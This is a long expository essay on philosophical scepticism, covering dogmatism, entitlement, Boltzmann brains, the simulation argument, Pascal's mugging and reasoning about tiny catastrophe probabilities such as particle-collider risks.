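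Moretti, in *Global scepticism, underdetermination and metaphysical possibility*, reviews the difficulties with inferring that the best explanation is true. Bas van Fraassen argued that what counts as a good explanation depends on the interests of the person asking, which shouldn't affect what is true. A defender of the inference must therefore show that better explanations are more likely to be true. It is hard to see how pure reasoning could show this, and an argument from the past success of good explanations would itself appeal to the best explanation of that success.

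*The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (Pryor 2000) argues that perception can justify beliefs directly. If it looks to someone as if there is a hand in front of them, that experience gives them some justification for believing that there is one, and they do not first need justification for believing anything else. They can lose this justification, for example by learning that the room is full of plastic hands. Pryor calls this view dogmatism, and White argues against it. Someone who is justified in believing that they have a hand can infer that they are not a handless brain, so on this view they do not need to argue against the vat hypothesis first.

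White's calculation appears to show that perception can justify a person in believing that this is a hand only if they have independent justification for denying that it is a fake. Nico Silins replied that a person may have this independent justification without their perceptual justification resting on it. Anyone with justification for believing that this is a hand also has justification for believing that a hand is a hand, but nobody bases the first belief on the second. Moretti answers in *The Bayesian Objection* that Silins must then find independent justification for denying every conceivable error, which is much harder than finding it for a truism.

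Moretti replies that White misdescribes the evidence. A person who sees a hand has an experience that represents a hand, and if the thing is a hand, it is not a fake. White instead takes the evidence to be the belief "it appears to me that this is a hand", which is about the person's mind and is compatible with the hand being a fake. Moretti's reply may work for people who never think about their experiences. But he agrees with White about people who also have beliefs about how things appear to them, and anyone wondering whether they are in a vat surely has such beliefs.

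The philosopher Crispin Wright agrees with White that independent justification is needed, but thinks it can be what Wright (2007), *The Perils of Dogmatism*, calls entitlement, a rational warrant that does not depend on evidence. He discusses G. E. Moore's proof, in which Moore held up a hand and inferred that there is an external world. On Wright's account, a person can learn from their senses that there is a hand only if they are already entitled to trust that there is a material world. In Wright (2014), *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, he describes the same structure in the cases of a visitor who sees zebras and infers that they are not disguised mules, and a listener who believes a stranger and infers that the stranger is truthful.

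Moretti reports the main objection, from Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins, that entitlement looks like a practical reason. We may have to trust our senses to find out anything, but that does not make them more likely to be trustworthy, and Reichenbach's defence of induction had the same limit.

### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can say that each of these grounds assumes what is in dispute. Vogel assumes that good explanations tend to be true, and Pryor assumes that experiences justify beliefs about the things they seem to show. Wright says openly that trust comes before evidence. Huemer assumes that he can tell which ways of dividing up the possibilities are natural.

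Pryor accepts that this is a fair description, but thinks it matters only to the ambitious project of refuting the sceptic using only premises that the sceptic accepts. He considers that project's prospects dim. The modest project is to find which step of the sceptic's argument we have good reason to reject by our own standards. For this, it is enough to ask why anyone should believe that we have no justification for denying that the demon is deceiving us. Without evidence to the contrary, Pryor points out, it seems reasonable to assume that we aren't its victims.

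Huemer argues that the sceptic needs probabilities too. The sceptic he criticises holds that beliefs about the external world have little justification, which is a claim about how probable those beliefs are. Someone who thinks that nobody can assess such probabilities should conclude that we do not know how well justified the beliefs are, not that they are poorly justified. The sceptic about sunrises faced the same difficulty, and had no grounds for saying that the sun would probably fail to rise.

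He also argues that some judgements of probability must be justified before any experience. We can't observe probabilities directly, so we have to infer them from observations, and each inference relies on a further judgement about how far those observations support it. This chain can't go back for ever or in a circle, so it must start with a judgement that needs no evidence. Hume used the same chain of reasoning but concluded that reason never justifies the starting point. Huemer reaches a different conclusion because he assumes that some judgements of probability are justified, which a sceptic of Hume's kind would not grant.

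### Giving up Bayes' rule

White and Weatherson's results also depend on the assumption that people should update by Bayes' rule. Weatherson thinks that anyone who wants to keep ordinary knowledge has two options. They can say that we know, before having any evidence, that we are not deceived, even though we could have been. Or they can say that rational people sometimes update in another way. He suspects the second option is better.

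Weatherson's reason is that Bayes' rule requires people to settle in advance how strongly each possible piece of evidence would support each hypothesis. He compares it to a rule that lets a person believe H on learning E only if they already believed "if E, then H". Under such a rule, all the reasoning would have to happen before the inquiry began, and inquirers would then only collect facts and apply it. He thinks people often cannot tell what a piece of evidence supports until they have it.

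According to Moretti, Weatherson proposed in 2007 to replace single credences with imprecise ones and to change the rule for updating them. This would help with a problem from the sunrise case, where a sceptic who started with an interval from 0 to 1 always kept the lower limit of 0 under the usual extension of Bayes' rule. Under a different rule, the experience of seeing a hand could raise the lower limit for having a hand but not for being a brain in a vat.

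The sceptic can then ask why it should favour the hand. Under Bayes' rule, a preference for the ordinary world has to be explicit in the prior. Weatherson's alternative puts the preference in the rule for responding to experience. That may describe human reasoning more accurately, but a rule that favoured the vat hypothesis would be just as easy to write down.

### Which possibilities are reasons for doubt

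Another response is that we need to worry about a sceptical hypothesis only if we have reason to believe that the world could really be that way, and being able to imagine it may not be enough. Moretti reports that Peter Kung defended this view in 2011.

Moretti argues that if sight gives a person some justification for believing that there is a hand, it also justifies them in believing that a hand is possible, since whatever is actual is possible. Nothing they see gives them a similar reason to think that a disembodied mind tricked by a demon is possible. The sceptic can only point out that we can conceive of such a mind, and Moretti doubts that this is evidence that it could exist.

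James Beebe objected with a case from Descartes, in which an all-powerful being makes us believe that 2 + 3 = 5 although it is false. That scenario is impossible, since 2 + 3 could not equal anything else, yet it still seems to threaten our confidence in arithmetic. Moretti answers that the case shows at most that some sceptical arguments do not need a real possibility. It does suggest that people are unsettled by the thought that they couldn't tell if they were wrong, whether or not the error is possible.

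Hawke (2016), in *Can Modal Skepticism Defeat Humean Skepticism?*, applies a similar idea to the past and the future. He follows van Inwagen, who thinks we know many ordinary possibilities, such as that the furniture could be rearranged, but not exotic ones, such as that transparent iron could exist. A world that came into existence two seconds ago would be an exotic possibility. Against Hume, Hawke argues that a person who has seen only green emeralds has reason to think that green emeralds are possible, but no reason to think that yellow ones are. He holds that reasonable belief depends only on what a person reasonably takes to be possible, so this person may expect the next emerald to be green.

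Hawke distinguishes having no reason to think something possible from having reason to think it impossible. Someone who has proved nothing about Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has no reason to call it impossible. Similarly, someone with no view on whether a world could begin with false memories has no ground for giving that hypothesis a credence of zero, and Hawke's argument does not determine how small the credence should be. Like Bayer and Norton, he restricts which hypotheses deserve discussion but leaves open the probability of those he excludes.

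The brain in a vat may also be less strange than the five-minute-old world, because surgeons have produced sensations by stimulating patients' brains. But a sceptic who mentions this relies on medical knowledge that would be worthless if the vat hypothesis were true.

### Whether knowledge leaves room for error

Huemer asks whether there is a nonzero probability that he is a brain in a vat and answers, "Of course; that's boring." Even if that probability is tiny, a sceptic may still say that nobody *knows* they are not a brain in a vat. Hendricks and Symons report that David Lewis thought it sounds contradictory to say that a person knows something but has not eliminated every possibility of error. Most philosophers nevertheless accept fallibilism, the view that people can know things on evidence that does not guarantee them.

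Immerman (2015), *Lotteries, Possibility and Skepticism*, describes a man reading in a library after parking his car on Avenue A. A friend suggests that an elephant on its way to a zoo might have escaped after an emergency landing and pushed the car several blocks away. Most fallibilists would say the man knows this did not happen. The friend then points out that thieves sometimes steal cars in that neighbourhood, and that the man has no reason to think they would spare his. This second suggestion sounds much more troubling because it resembles a lottery in which some ticket must win.

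Huemer gives a reason for treating the lottery and the brain in a vat differently. A ticket holder has the same grounds for thinking each ticket will lose, and knows that those grounds lead to a false belief about one ticket. We do not know that any sceptical hypothesis is true, so our grounds for rejecting the vat do not have this defect.

Immerman argues that the difference is an illusion. Norm holds a ticket in an ordinary lottery, with a one in a billion chance of winning. Priv holds the only ticket in a private lottery, and wins if a cat she has never met rescues a drowning baby within a year, which is equally improbable. If Priv knows that she will lose and Norm does not, then she would stop knowing it if other people entered private lotteries of their own, which seems absurd. A third person has no ticket but has the same evidence about the cat as Priv. If this person knows that the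 cat will not rescue a baby, it is hard to deny that Norm knows he will lose. So we should either accept that Norm knows this or admit that mere possibilities of error defeat much of what we claim to know.

Weatherson chooses the first option, with a qualification. He quotes Lewis's example of Bill, who gambles away his spare cash and who we know will never be rich. For most purposes the chance that Bill will win is too small to matter, so we can believe outright that he won't. Once someone asks whether the chance is exactly zero, the difference between a tiny chance and none matters, and on Weatherson's view we no longer have the belief that would count as knowledge.

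This would explain why a conversation with a sceptic can seem to destroy knowledge without producing any new evidence. Mentioning Bill's chance of winning, for example, doesn't change it. If "know" requires ruling out every possible error, the second neighbour can likewise admit to not knowing that there is no ghost in the attic, but in that sense the neighbour also doesn't know that an elephant has not moved the car.

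## Boltzmann brains and simulated people: theories that imply most observers are deceived

Two sceptical hypotheses come with some support, whereas people who suggest that we are brains in vats do not usually offer evidence that any such brains exist. On some readings of modern cosmology, the universe will eventually contain far more brains with false memories than people with true ones. Some forecasts about computers imply that most people with experiences like ours are simulated. If we have good reason to accept either theory, the hypothesis it supports has more in its favour than the fact that nobody can refute it.

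### Brains that form by chance

A Boltzmann brain is a chance arrangement of matter that is briefly conscious and seems to remember a life that never took place. It is named after the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained in the nineteenth century why disorder tends to grow. The entropy of a system depends on how many arrangements of its particles look the same from outside. Milk spread evenly through a cup of coffee can be arranged in far more ways than milk in one part of the cup, so particles that move at random nearly always spread out. The second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of a closed system does not fall, is therefore overwhelmingly probable but not certain. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) gives the probability of a chance fall in entropy of size ΔS as proportional to e^(−ΔS).

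Boltzmann once suggested that the universe is infinitely old and as disordered as it can be, and that we live in a region where chance has briefly produced some order. In 1931 Arthur Eddington pointed out a flaw in this idea. Small fluctuations into order are so much more common than large ones that most observers produced by chance should find only as much order around them as they need to exist. The smallest fluctuation that could produce an observer is probably a single brain surrounded by almost nothing.

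Such a brain's memories would not record anything. Carroll compares them to a photograph of a birthday party that forms by chance. We should not infer from the photograph that there was a party, because chance is far more likely to produce the photograph alone than the photograph and the party.

### Why a long-lived universe would be full of them

Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each with about the volume of the observable universe, 10⁷⁸ cubic centimetres. One lasts 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the present age of ours. The other lasts e^(10^122) seconds, long enough for almost any arrangement of its contents to occur.

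To estimate how often brains form, Carroll assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, or about a gram of matter. In the distant future, the only raw material would be extremely cold radiation. It would take about 10⁶⁶ particles of that radiation to supply the energy in a gram of matter, so making the brain lowers the entropy by about 10⁶⁶. The rate at which brains form is therefore about e^(−10^66). Multiplying this by the volume and lifetime of each universe gives the expected number of brains:

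Short-lived universe: 10⁹⁶ × e^(−10^66) ≈ 0

Long-lived universe: e^(10^122) × e^(−10^66) ≈ e^(10^122)

The brain's improbability hardly affects the second result, because subtracting 10⁶⁶ from 10¹²² changes it by only one part in 10⁵⁶. Even a brain a thousand times heavier would make a negligible difference. Carroll puts the number of ordinary observers in each universe between 10¹¹, roughly the number of people who have ever lived on Earth, and 10¹²⁴. Ordinary observers therefore greatly outnumber Boltzmann brains in the first universe but are a negligible minority in the second.

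Our own universe may be of the second kind. In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that its expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If so, the universe may expand forever without cooling below a fixed temperature just above absolute zero, and it would then resemble Boltzmann's eternal gas.

Carroll does not think this settles the matter. He and two colleagues have argued that the quantum state of such an empty universe would not change over time, so no brains would form in it. Their argument depends on a disputed view of what it means for something to happen in quantum mechanics. Empty space might also decay into a different state before any brains could form. So cosmology gives some support to the idea of a universe full of Boltzmann brains, but that support could disappear as the physics develops.

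### From a count to a credence

If most observers are Boltzmann brains, we can't rule out being one just by looking around, even though a lone brain in space would be unlikely to see an office and two arms. Carroll illustrates this with an imaginary conversation between two scientists. One points out that she can observe the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Her colleague replies that the radiation reaching her telescope could also have formed by chance. She waits a second, looks again and finds that it is still there. But in a sufficiently long-lived universe, nearly all the observers who seem to remember making this check will also have formed by chance.

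To get from these numbers to a credence, we need a rule about which observer to think we are. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, defends one called centre indifference. Under this rule, if your evidence is compatible with your being either of two observers in the same world, you should give the two possibilities equal credence. Suppose 1,000 observers in the history of the world have exactly your experiences and 999 of them are Boltzmann brains. Your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should then be 999/1,000. We cannot favour either possibility as the simpler theory, because both describe the same world.

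The principle of indifference gave conflicting answers about the sunrise because people could list the alternatives in different ways. Centre indifference partly avoids this problem because the world itself contains a definite set of observers, although counting them becomes difficult if the universe is infinite.

It also matters which observers we count. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki imagined an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures lived on Jupiter. If we reason as though we were drawn at random from all the intelligent observers in the solar system, the fact that we are human lowers that chance to below 1%, even though nobody has looked at Jupiter. Carroll avoids this result by counting only observers with exactly our evidence, which excludes the creatures on Jupiter but not Boltzmann brains that share our memories and impressions.

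*Realism about the external world* (2026) treats the probability that a person is an ordinary observer as an open question that may have no right answer.

### Whether the belief undermines itself

Carroll rejects theories in which Boltzmann brains dominate the universe because he considers them cognitively unstable, meaning that nobody can believe such a theory and also believe that they have good reasons for doing so. Someone who concludes that they are a Boltzmann brain has relied on what they remember of physics. If they are right, those memories formed by chance, and they have no reason to trust that conclusion.

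He therefore recommends giving these universes a prior credence of zero, or very close to it. He does not claim to have evidence against them. He accepts that we may live in one, and says no observation could noticeably lower our credence that we do, since the observation might also be a product of chance.

This is a reason not to hold the belief, but it does not seem to be a reason to think it false. The lifetime of the universe does not depend on what its inhabitants can justifiably believe. If it lasts long enough, nearly every observer in exactly our state of mind who follows Carroll's advice will be mistaken. Carroll defends the low prior partly on pragmatic grounds, saying that a theory is not worth entertaining if it leaves us with no confidence in science. Pritchard and Jenkins's objection to Wright's idea of entitlement applies here too, because needing to trust our memories does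 not make them more likely to be accurate.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, is disturbed by the idea that rejecting these theories requires a special principle. He thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough. If he is right, there is reason to think the hypothesis is improbable as well as unbelievable.

### The pill that scrambles labels

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. He imagines someone who swallows a pill from a bottle they believe contains aspirin, then reads the label. It describes Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If they took Labelscramble, they cannot trust what they read, so they seem to have no reason to think they took it. If they did not, their eyesight is fine and they should believe the label, which means they did take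 it.

Elga considers three versions of the story and shows that Bayes' rule gives a stable answer once we specify what else could have made the person see that label.

In the first case, the person was certain beforehand that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could disturb their eyesight, so they should be certain that they took it. Their impression of the label is evidence that they are having a hallucination that happens to be accurate.

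In the second, many things could have gone wrong, such as a printing error, an eye disease or some other drug. If there were a hundred equally probable faults, each equally likely to produce this impression, the person should be confident that something is wrong but give each fault a credence of only about 1%.

In the third, Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings, almost all of them gibberish. So seeing a readable description of a drug is nearly decisive evidence that the person did not take Labelscramble.

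Elga thinks the Boltzmann case may well resemble the third version. An ordinary person in a small universe without Boltzmann brains is not very likely to come across strong evidence that the universe is large. But if a Boltzmann brain could have almost any experience, it is far less likely to experience reading a coherent paper on cosmology. The evidence then strongly favours the small universe, so we are probably not Boltzmann brains, even without Carroll's special prior.

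It also oddly implies that apparent evidence for a large universe should leave us confident that the universe is small. This follows only if we accept centre indifference. Without it, we could conclude that we are ordinary people in a large universe, and Elga finds no instability in that belief either.

### Accepting the cosmology without the scepticism

In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) accept the large universe and reject centre indifference. They assume we already have some answer to ordinary scepticism, and so are confident, before hearing about cosmology, that we are not Boltzmann brains. They then use Bayes' rule to ask whether our total evidence should change our minds.

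If the prior odds of being a Boltzmann brain were 1 to 100, our evidence would have to be 100 times as probable for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary observer for the two hypotheses to be equally probable. Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that it is less probable. An ordinary observer's experiences have to be coherent enough to represent their surroundings, whereas a Boltzmann brain could have any jumble of sensations. The result is the same if we describe the evidence as facts about our surroundings, such as that there is an apple here, since a Boltzmann brain floating in empty space would most likely have no apple near it.

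A sceptic could propose that we are Boltzmann brains that happen to have coherent experiences. As with the brain in a vat, our evidence raises the probability of this narrower hypothesis but lowers the probability that we are Boltzmann brains at all.

So we could learn that the universe will contain a vast number of brains with experiences exactly like ours and still be confident that we are not among them. Dogramaci had already defended holding both beliefs by appealing to the rule that we should use all our evidence. Most mammals cannot fly, for example, but we should not infer that a particular mammal can't fly if we know it is a bat.

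Dogramaci and Schoenfield also argue directly against centre indifference. Suppose a large universe contains a million Boltzmann brains with your experiences for every ordinary observer who has them. If your credence that you are one of those brains is 30%, centre indifference limits your credence that you are an ordinary observer in a large universe to 0.00003%. Suppose the remaining 70% or so goes to being an ordinary observer in a small universe. If you then assume that you are an ordinary observer, the probability that the universe is large falls to about 4 in 10 million.

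The general proof also needs the premise that a Boltzmann brain's experiences are random and so give it no information about the universe. Given this premise, an ordinary observer's evidence can never make it more likely than not that most observers with that evidence are Boltzmann brains, even if the observer seems to have examined a huge sample of them. Dogramaci and Schoenfield find this absurd, because a reliable observer ought to be able to look at the universe and believe what they see.

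Pittard replies that the objection rests on subtle confusions. Part of the disagreement may be about the word "ordinary". Dogramaci and Schoenfield use it for observers whose senses are reliable, while Pittard uses it for anyone who is not a Boltzmann brain, including people who are dreaming or victims of a hoax. Someone who is ordinary only in Pittard's sense and seems to have overwhelming evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains might reasonably suspect that they are dreaming or being hoaxed.

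Pittard thinks that this suspicion is the real sceptical threat. Suppose you remember reading that cosmologists agree that their best-supported models imply a vast number of Boltzmann brains with your experiences. One of the following must then be true:

1. The models are right about the brains.
2. Cosmologists do agree about what the models imply, but there are not that many such brains.
3. There are not that many such brains and cosmologists do not agree, so something has misled you about what they think.

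If you accept centre indifference, the first possibility implies that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. The third implies that you are badly wrong about what scientists have said, perhaps because of a conspiracy or a hallucination. Only the second lets you go on trusting your general picture of the world. Pittard thinks that if the evidence for the brains seemed as strong as the evidence for many galaxies, the second possibility might be less probable than the third. You would then have reason to doubt your picture of the world without thinking you were probably a Boltzmann brain.

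Pittard concedes that the present evidence is too weak to create much of this pressure. Cosmology is so unsettled that it would not be very surprising if current models were wrong about Boltzmann brains.

### What trusting a memory assumes

All of these replies give a high prior to the hypothesis that our memories are mostly accurate, or at least begin by assuming it. In *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) argue that every kind of memory we rely on for information about the past, including our own, depends on the second law of thermodynamics. In the same way, we infer from footprints on a beach that somebody walked there because we assume that the sand was smooth beforehand. But our evidence for the second law consists of records of past experiments, so we are relying on the law and the records to justify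 each other.

The laws of motion do not help, because they work equally well forwards and backwards in time. If all we know is that entropy is low at one moment, we should expect it to be higher both after that moment and before it. Wolpert and colleagues show that several hypotheses about the past have the same mathematical form and differ only in which moment they start from:

| Hypothesis | Moment of assumed low entropy | What this implies about records |
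|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann brain hypothesis | Now | Records of the past are products of chance |
| A variant set in 1000 CE | The year 1000 | Records of later events can be accurate, but not those of earlier ones |
| Past hypothesis | The Big Bang | Records can be accurate throughout history |

The middle row is a problem for Carroll's reply. It resembles Russell's five-minute-old world, except that the world began early enough for all of modern physics to have really happened. Someone who believes this can trust the experiments that led them to it, so the belief is not cognitively unstable, but it still implies that the Roman Empire never existed.

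Wolpert and colleagues hold that we should take into account every moment at which we have good reason to think we know the universe's entropy. We have reason to think it was very low at the Big Bang and is higher now, though still far from its maximum. Taking both into account rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, but the evidence about the Big Bang comes from astronomers' records, so we have to trust those records first.

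They conclude that instability is a fault in one argument for the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and does not show that the hypothesis is false. They also say that the hypothesis and the second law are equally legitimate, because each relies on an arbitrary choice of moment. A prior can still make one more probable than the other, but it has to come from somewhere other than the records, just as Hume's Uniformity Principle had to come from somewhere other than experience.

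### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about computers in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines that advanced civilisations might simulate their own ancestors in detail. He estimates that simulating the mental life of everyone in human history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could do this in a millionth of a second.

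Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that survive long enough to build such computers. Let i be the fraction of those that choose to simulate their ancestors, and n the average number of simulations that each of these runs. If every history, real or simulated, contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people who are simulated is

p × i × n / (p × i × n + 1)

The 1 stands for each civilisation's real history. Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand survives, that only one in a thousand of the survivors runs simulations, and that each of these runs a billion. Then p × i × n is 1,000, and about 99.9% of people are simulated. Because n could be enormous, the fraction is close to 1 unless p or i is close to zero. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

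1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to build such computers.
2. Almost none of those that do are interested in simulating their ancestors.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

Bostrom thinks that if the third claim is true, we are almost certainly simulated. This step relies on an indifference premise, that someone who knows only that a fraction x of people with experiences like theirs are simulated should have a credence of x that they are simulated too. He compares this to someone who knows what share of the population has a harmless genetic sequence but has no other information about whether they have it.

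Bostrom suggested that, given our ignorance, we should divide our credence roughly evenly among the three claims. He did not claim that we are simulated. So his argument supports substantial credence in the simulation hypothesis only if we have no good reason to prefer the first or second claim.

### How simulated people differ from Boltzmann brains

The best reply to the Boltzmann argument was that a chance brain would probably not have experiences as coherent as ours. People in a simulation of history would have coherent experiences, because the simulation is meant to copy the lives of people like us. Dogramaci and Schoenfield say the likelihoods decide this case too, but do not try to estimate them.

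Their argument against centre indifference is also weaker here, because it relied on the premise that a Boltzmann brain's experiences provide no evidence about the universe. A simulated person's experiences might provide a good deal of evidence about the simulators' world, if the simulators copied their own history accurately.

The belief that one is simulated is less unstable than the belief that one is a Boltzmann brain. A simulated person's memory of breakfast comes from an earlier stage of the simulation, so they can rely on it when deciding what to have for lunch. They may be mistaken only about what their world is ultimately made of. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that most of their beliefs would still be true, because their tables and chairs would be real objects made of information.

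Bostrom's argument is still somewhat unstable, because his estimates of computing power rely on the physics we observe, and if we are simulated, the simulators' world may have different physics. A defender can answer that our physics is misleading in this way only if we are simulated, which the argument makes probable. But we could then no longer use the argument to estimate how many simulations there are.

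The main weakness of the simulation argument is that its premises are forecasts. We can observe the expansion of the universe, but we have never observed a civilisation that simulates its ancestors. Anyone who thinks that consciousness needs a living brain, or that such simulations would be pointless or cruel, can reject the third claim without rejecting any established science.

### Attempts to show that we are not simulated

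In 2025 the Italian astrophysicist Franco Vazza published *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. Computers need energy to store and process information, and Vazza estimates how much it would take to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a coarse version of the Earth that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos, particles that pass through most matter. In every case, the energy or power needed is either physically impossible or astronomically large. He concludes that no universe with the same properties as ours could be simulating it, however advanced its technology.

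This does not fully answer Bostrom, whose simulators would simulate brains and add other details only when somebody looked closely. Writing a plausible reading into a neutrino detector would take far less energy than simulating the neutrino. It is unclear whether the simulators could keep such readings consistent across thousands of laboratories.

Vazza's calculation also does not apply to simulators whose physics differs from ours, as he acknowledges. Universes with very different physical properties could still produce a simulation of this one.

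*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), by Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino, attempts a more general refutation. They suppose that a final theory of physics would consist of axioms from which an algorithm could derive everything else. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues infer that there are facts about the physical world that no algorithm can derive. A simulation is an algorithm, so they conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation.

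If this argument worked, it would also apply to simulators with different physics, provided that their computers ran algorithms. But Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove, and a simulation does not have to prove anything about the world it produces. In a simple program called the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. Any computer can calculate the next step, but no algorithm can answer every question about what a pattern will eventually do. People living in such a world would find undecidable questions in it even though it was a computation. Faizal and colleagues would need to show that something happens in nature that no algorithm could produce, and undecidable questions alone do not show this.

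Nobody has refuted the hypothesis that simulators with unfamiliar physics created our world, but the simulation argument offers it little support. Bostrom's formula counts simulations run by civilisations like ours, on computers that our physics allows. If Vazza is right that such simulations are impossible, the fraction of people who live in them is zero. We have no estimate of how many simulations there are in universes with other laws, so we cannot calculate a fraction from which to derive a credence.

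## Pascal's mugging: tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The reply that a hypothesis is possible but too improbable to bother with may not be enough when the stakes are high, and a stranger can claim any stakes they like. Suppose a stranger asks for five pounds and says that, without it, they will use magic powers to kill 10³⁰ people in another universe. Nobody can check this, and you give it a credence of one in 10²⁰. The expected number of deaths is the number threatened multiplied by its probability:

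10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁰

That is ten billion lives, more than the population of the Earth. A person who always chooses the option with the best expected result should apparently hand over the money.

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. He named it after the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that any chance of eternal life in heaven outweighs whatever a believer gives up on Earth. In Yudkowsky's version, a mugger relies on a large finite stake instead of an infinite one.

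*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned the case into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to come back the next day with ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger has a one in a thousand chance of keeping his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal then lowers his credence because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

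The mugger now claims magic powers, which remove any limit on what he can deliver. Pascal agrees that this is possible but gives it "a very, very low probability". When pressed for a figure, he says there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has the powers and will keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he would give up, and he hands over the wallet.

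Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to state a single probability that the mugger would keep any promise, before hearing the offer. However small a nonzero probability he had chosen, the mugger could have promised a reward large enough to outweigh it.

### Stakes that grow faster than the credence shrinks

Pascal could instead have kept lowering his credence as the promises grew, as he did with the money. To protect himself, he would have had to lower it at least as fast as the stakes rose. A simplicity prior does not fall that fast, because a huge number can have a very short description. 10⁶⁰ is 10³⁰ times as large as 10³⁰, but both take four digits to write.

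Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a world in which the stranger has magic powers, and each bit halves the credence. The credence is then about 10⁻³⁰¹. If the stranger threatens 10⁴⁰⁰ lives, the expected deaths are still about 10⁹⁹. Changing the exponent in the threat from 30 to 400 adds one digit, which divides the credence by about ten.

In Yudkowsky's own example, the mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27 and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, while 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes with that many levels, each the exponent of the one below. Yudkowsky accepted that the magic powers would be far more complicated to specify than the English words suggest. But even multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as there are letters in the Bible would hardly reduce it.

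Yudkowsky was concerned about artificial intelligence. A person would laugh at the mugger, but a machine built to multiply probabilities by stakes would have no other standard for rejecting the result. He said he had no satisfactory solution and invited readers to find one.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

You could say that your credence is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ rather than 10⁻²⁰. Scientists do sometimes give very small figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophes. But such a figure depends on an argument that may contain a mistake.

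Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that a report's argument about it is sound. The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be one in a thousand. The total is

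10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. It would still be about one in a million if the report had given a figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ or called the catastrophe impossible. To lower it, we would need to show that the argument is more reliable, or that the danger is small even if the argument fails.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. They also mention that NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

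Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One suggested danger was strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Before an American collider began running, physicists put this risk at less than two in a billion per year, based on the collisions that cosmic rays constantly cause in space. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument was 0.3%, far larger than the risk they were estimating.

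The safety case had a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only where their planet has survived. People would therefore find that Earth had survived even if such disasters were common in the universe. They corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger.

In 2008 the worry was that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which would still hold if the ones before it failed:

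1. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once.
2. If it did not evaporate, it would be dangerous only if it could quickly shed its electric charge, which known physics suggests it could not.
3. If it could, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes of the same kind would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

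Ord and colleagues admired this structure but did not think it settled the matter. With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping the expected deaths below 1,000 required a risk below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the report had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The collider started up that year and has not destroyed the Earth, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

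Although a mistake can in general make an estimate too high as easily as too low, nearly every alternative to an estimate close to zero is higher. Ord and colleagues also allow for error in their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's one in a billion is right, the overall estimate is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

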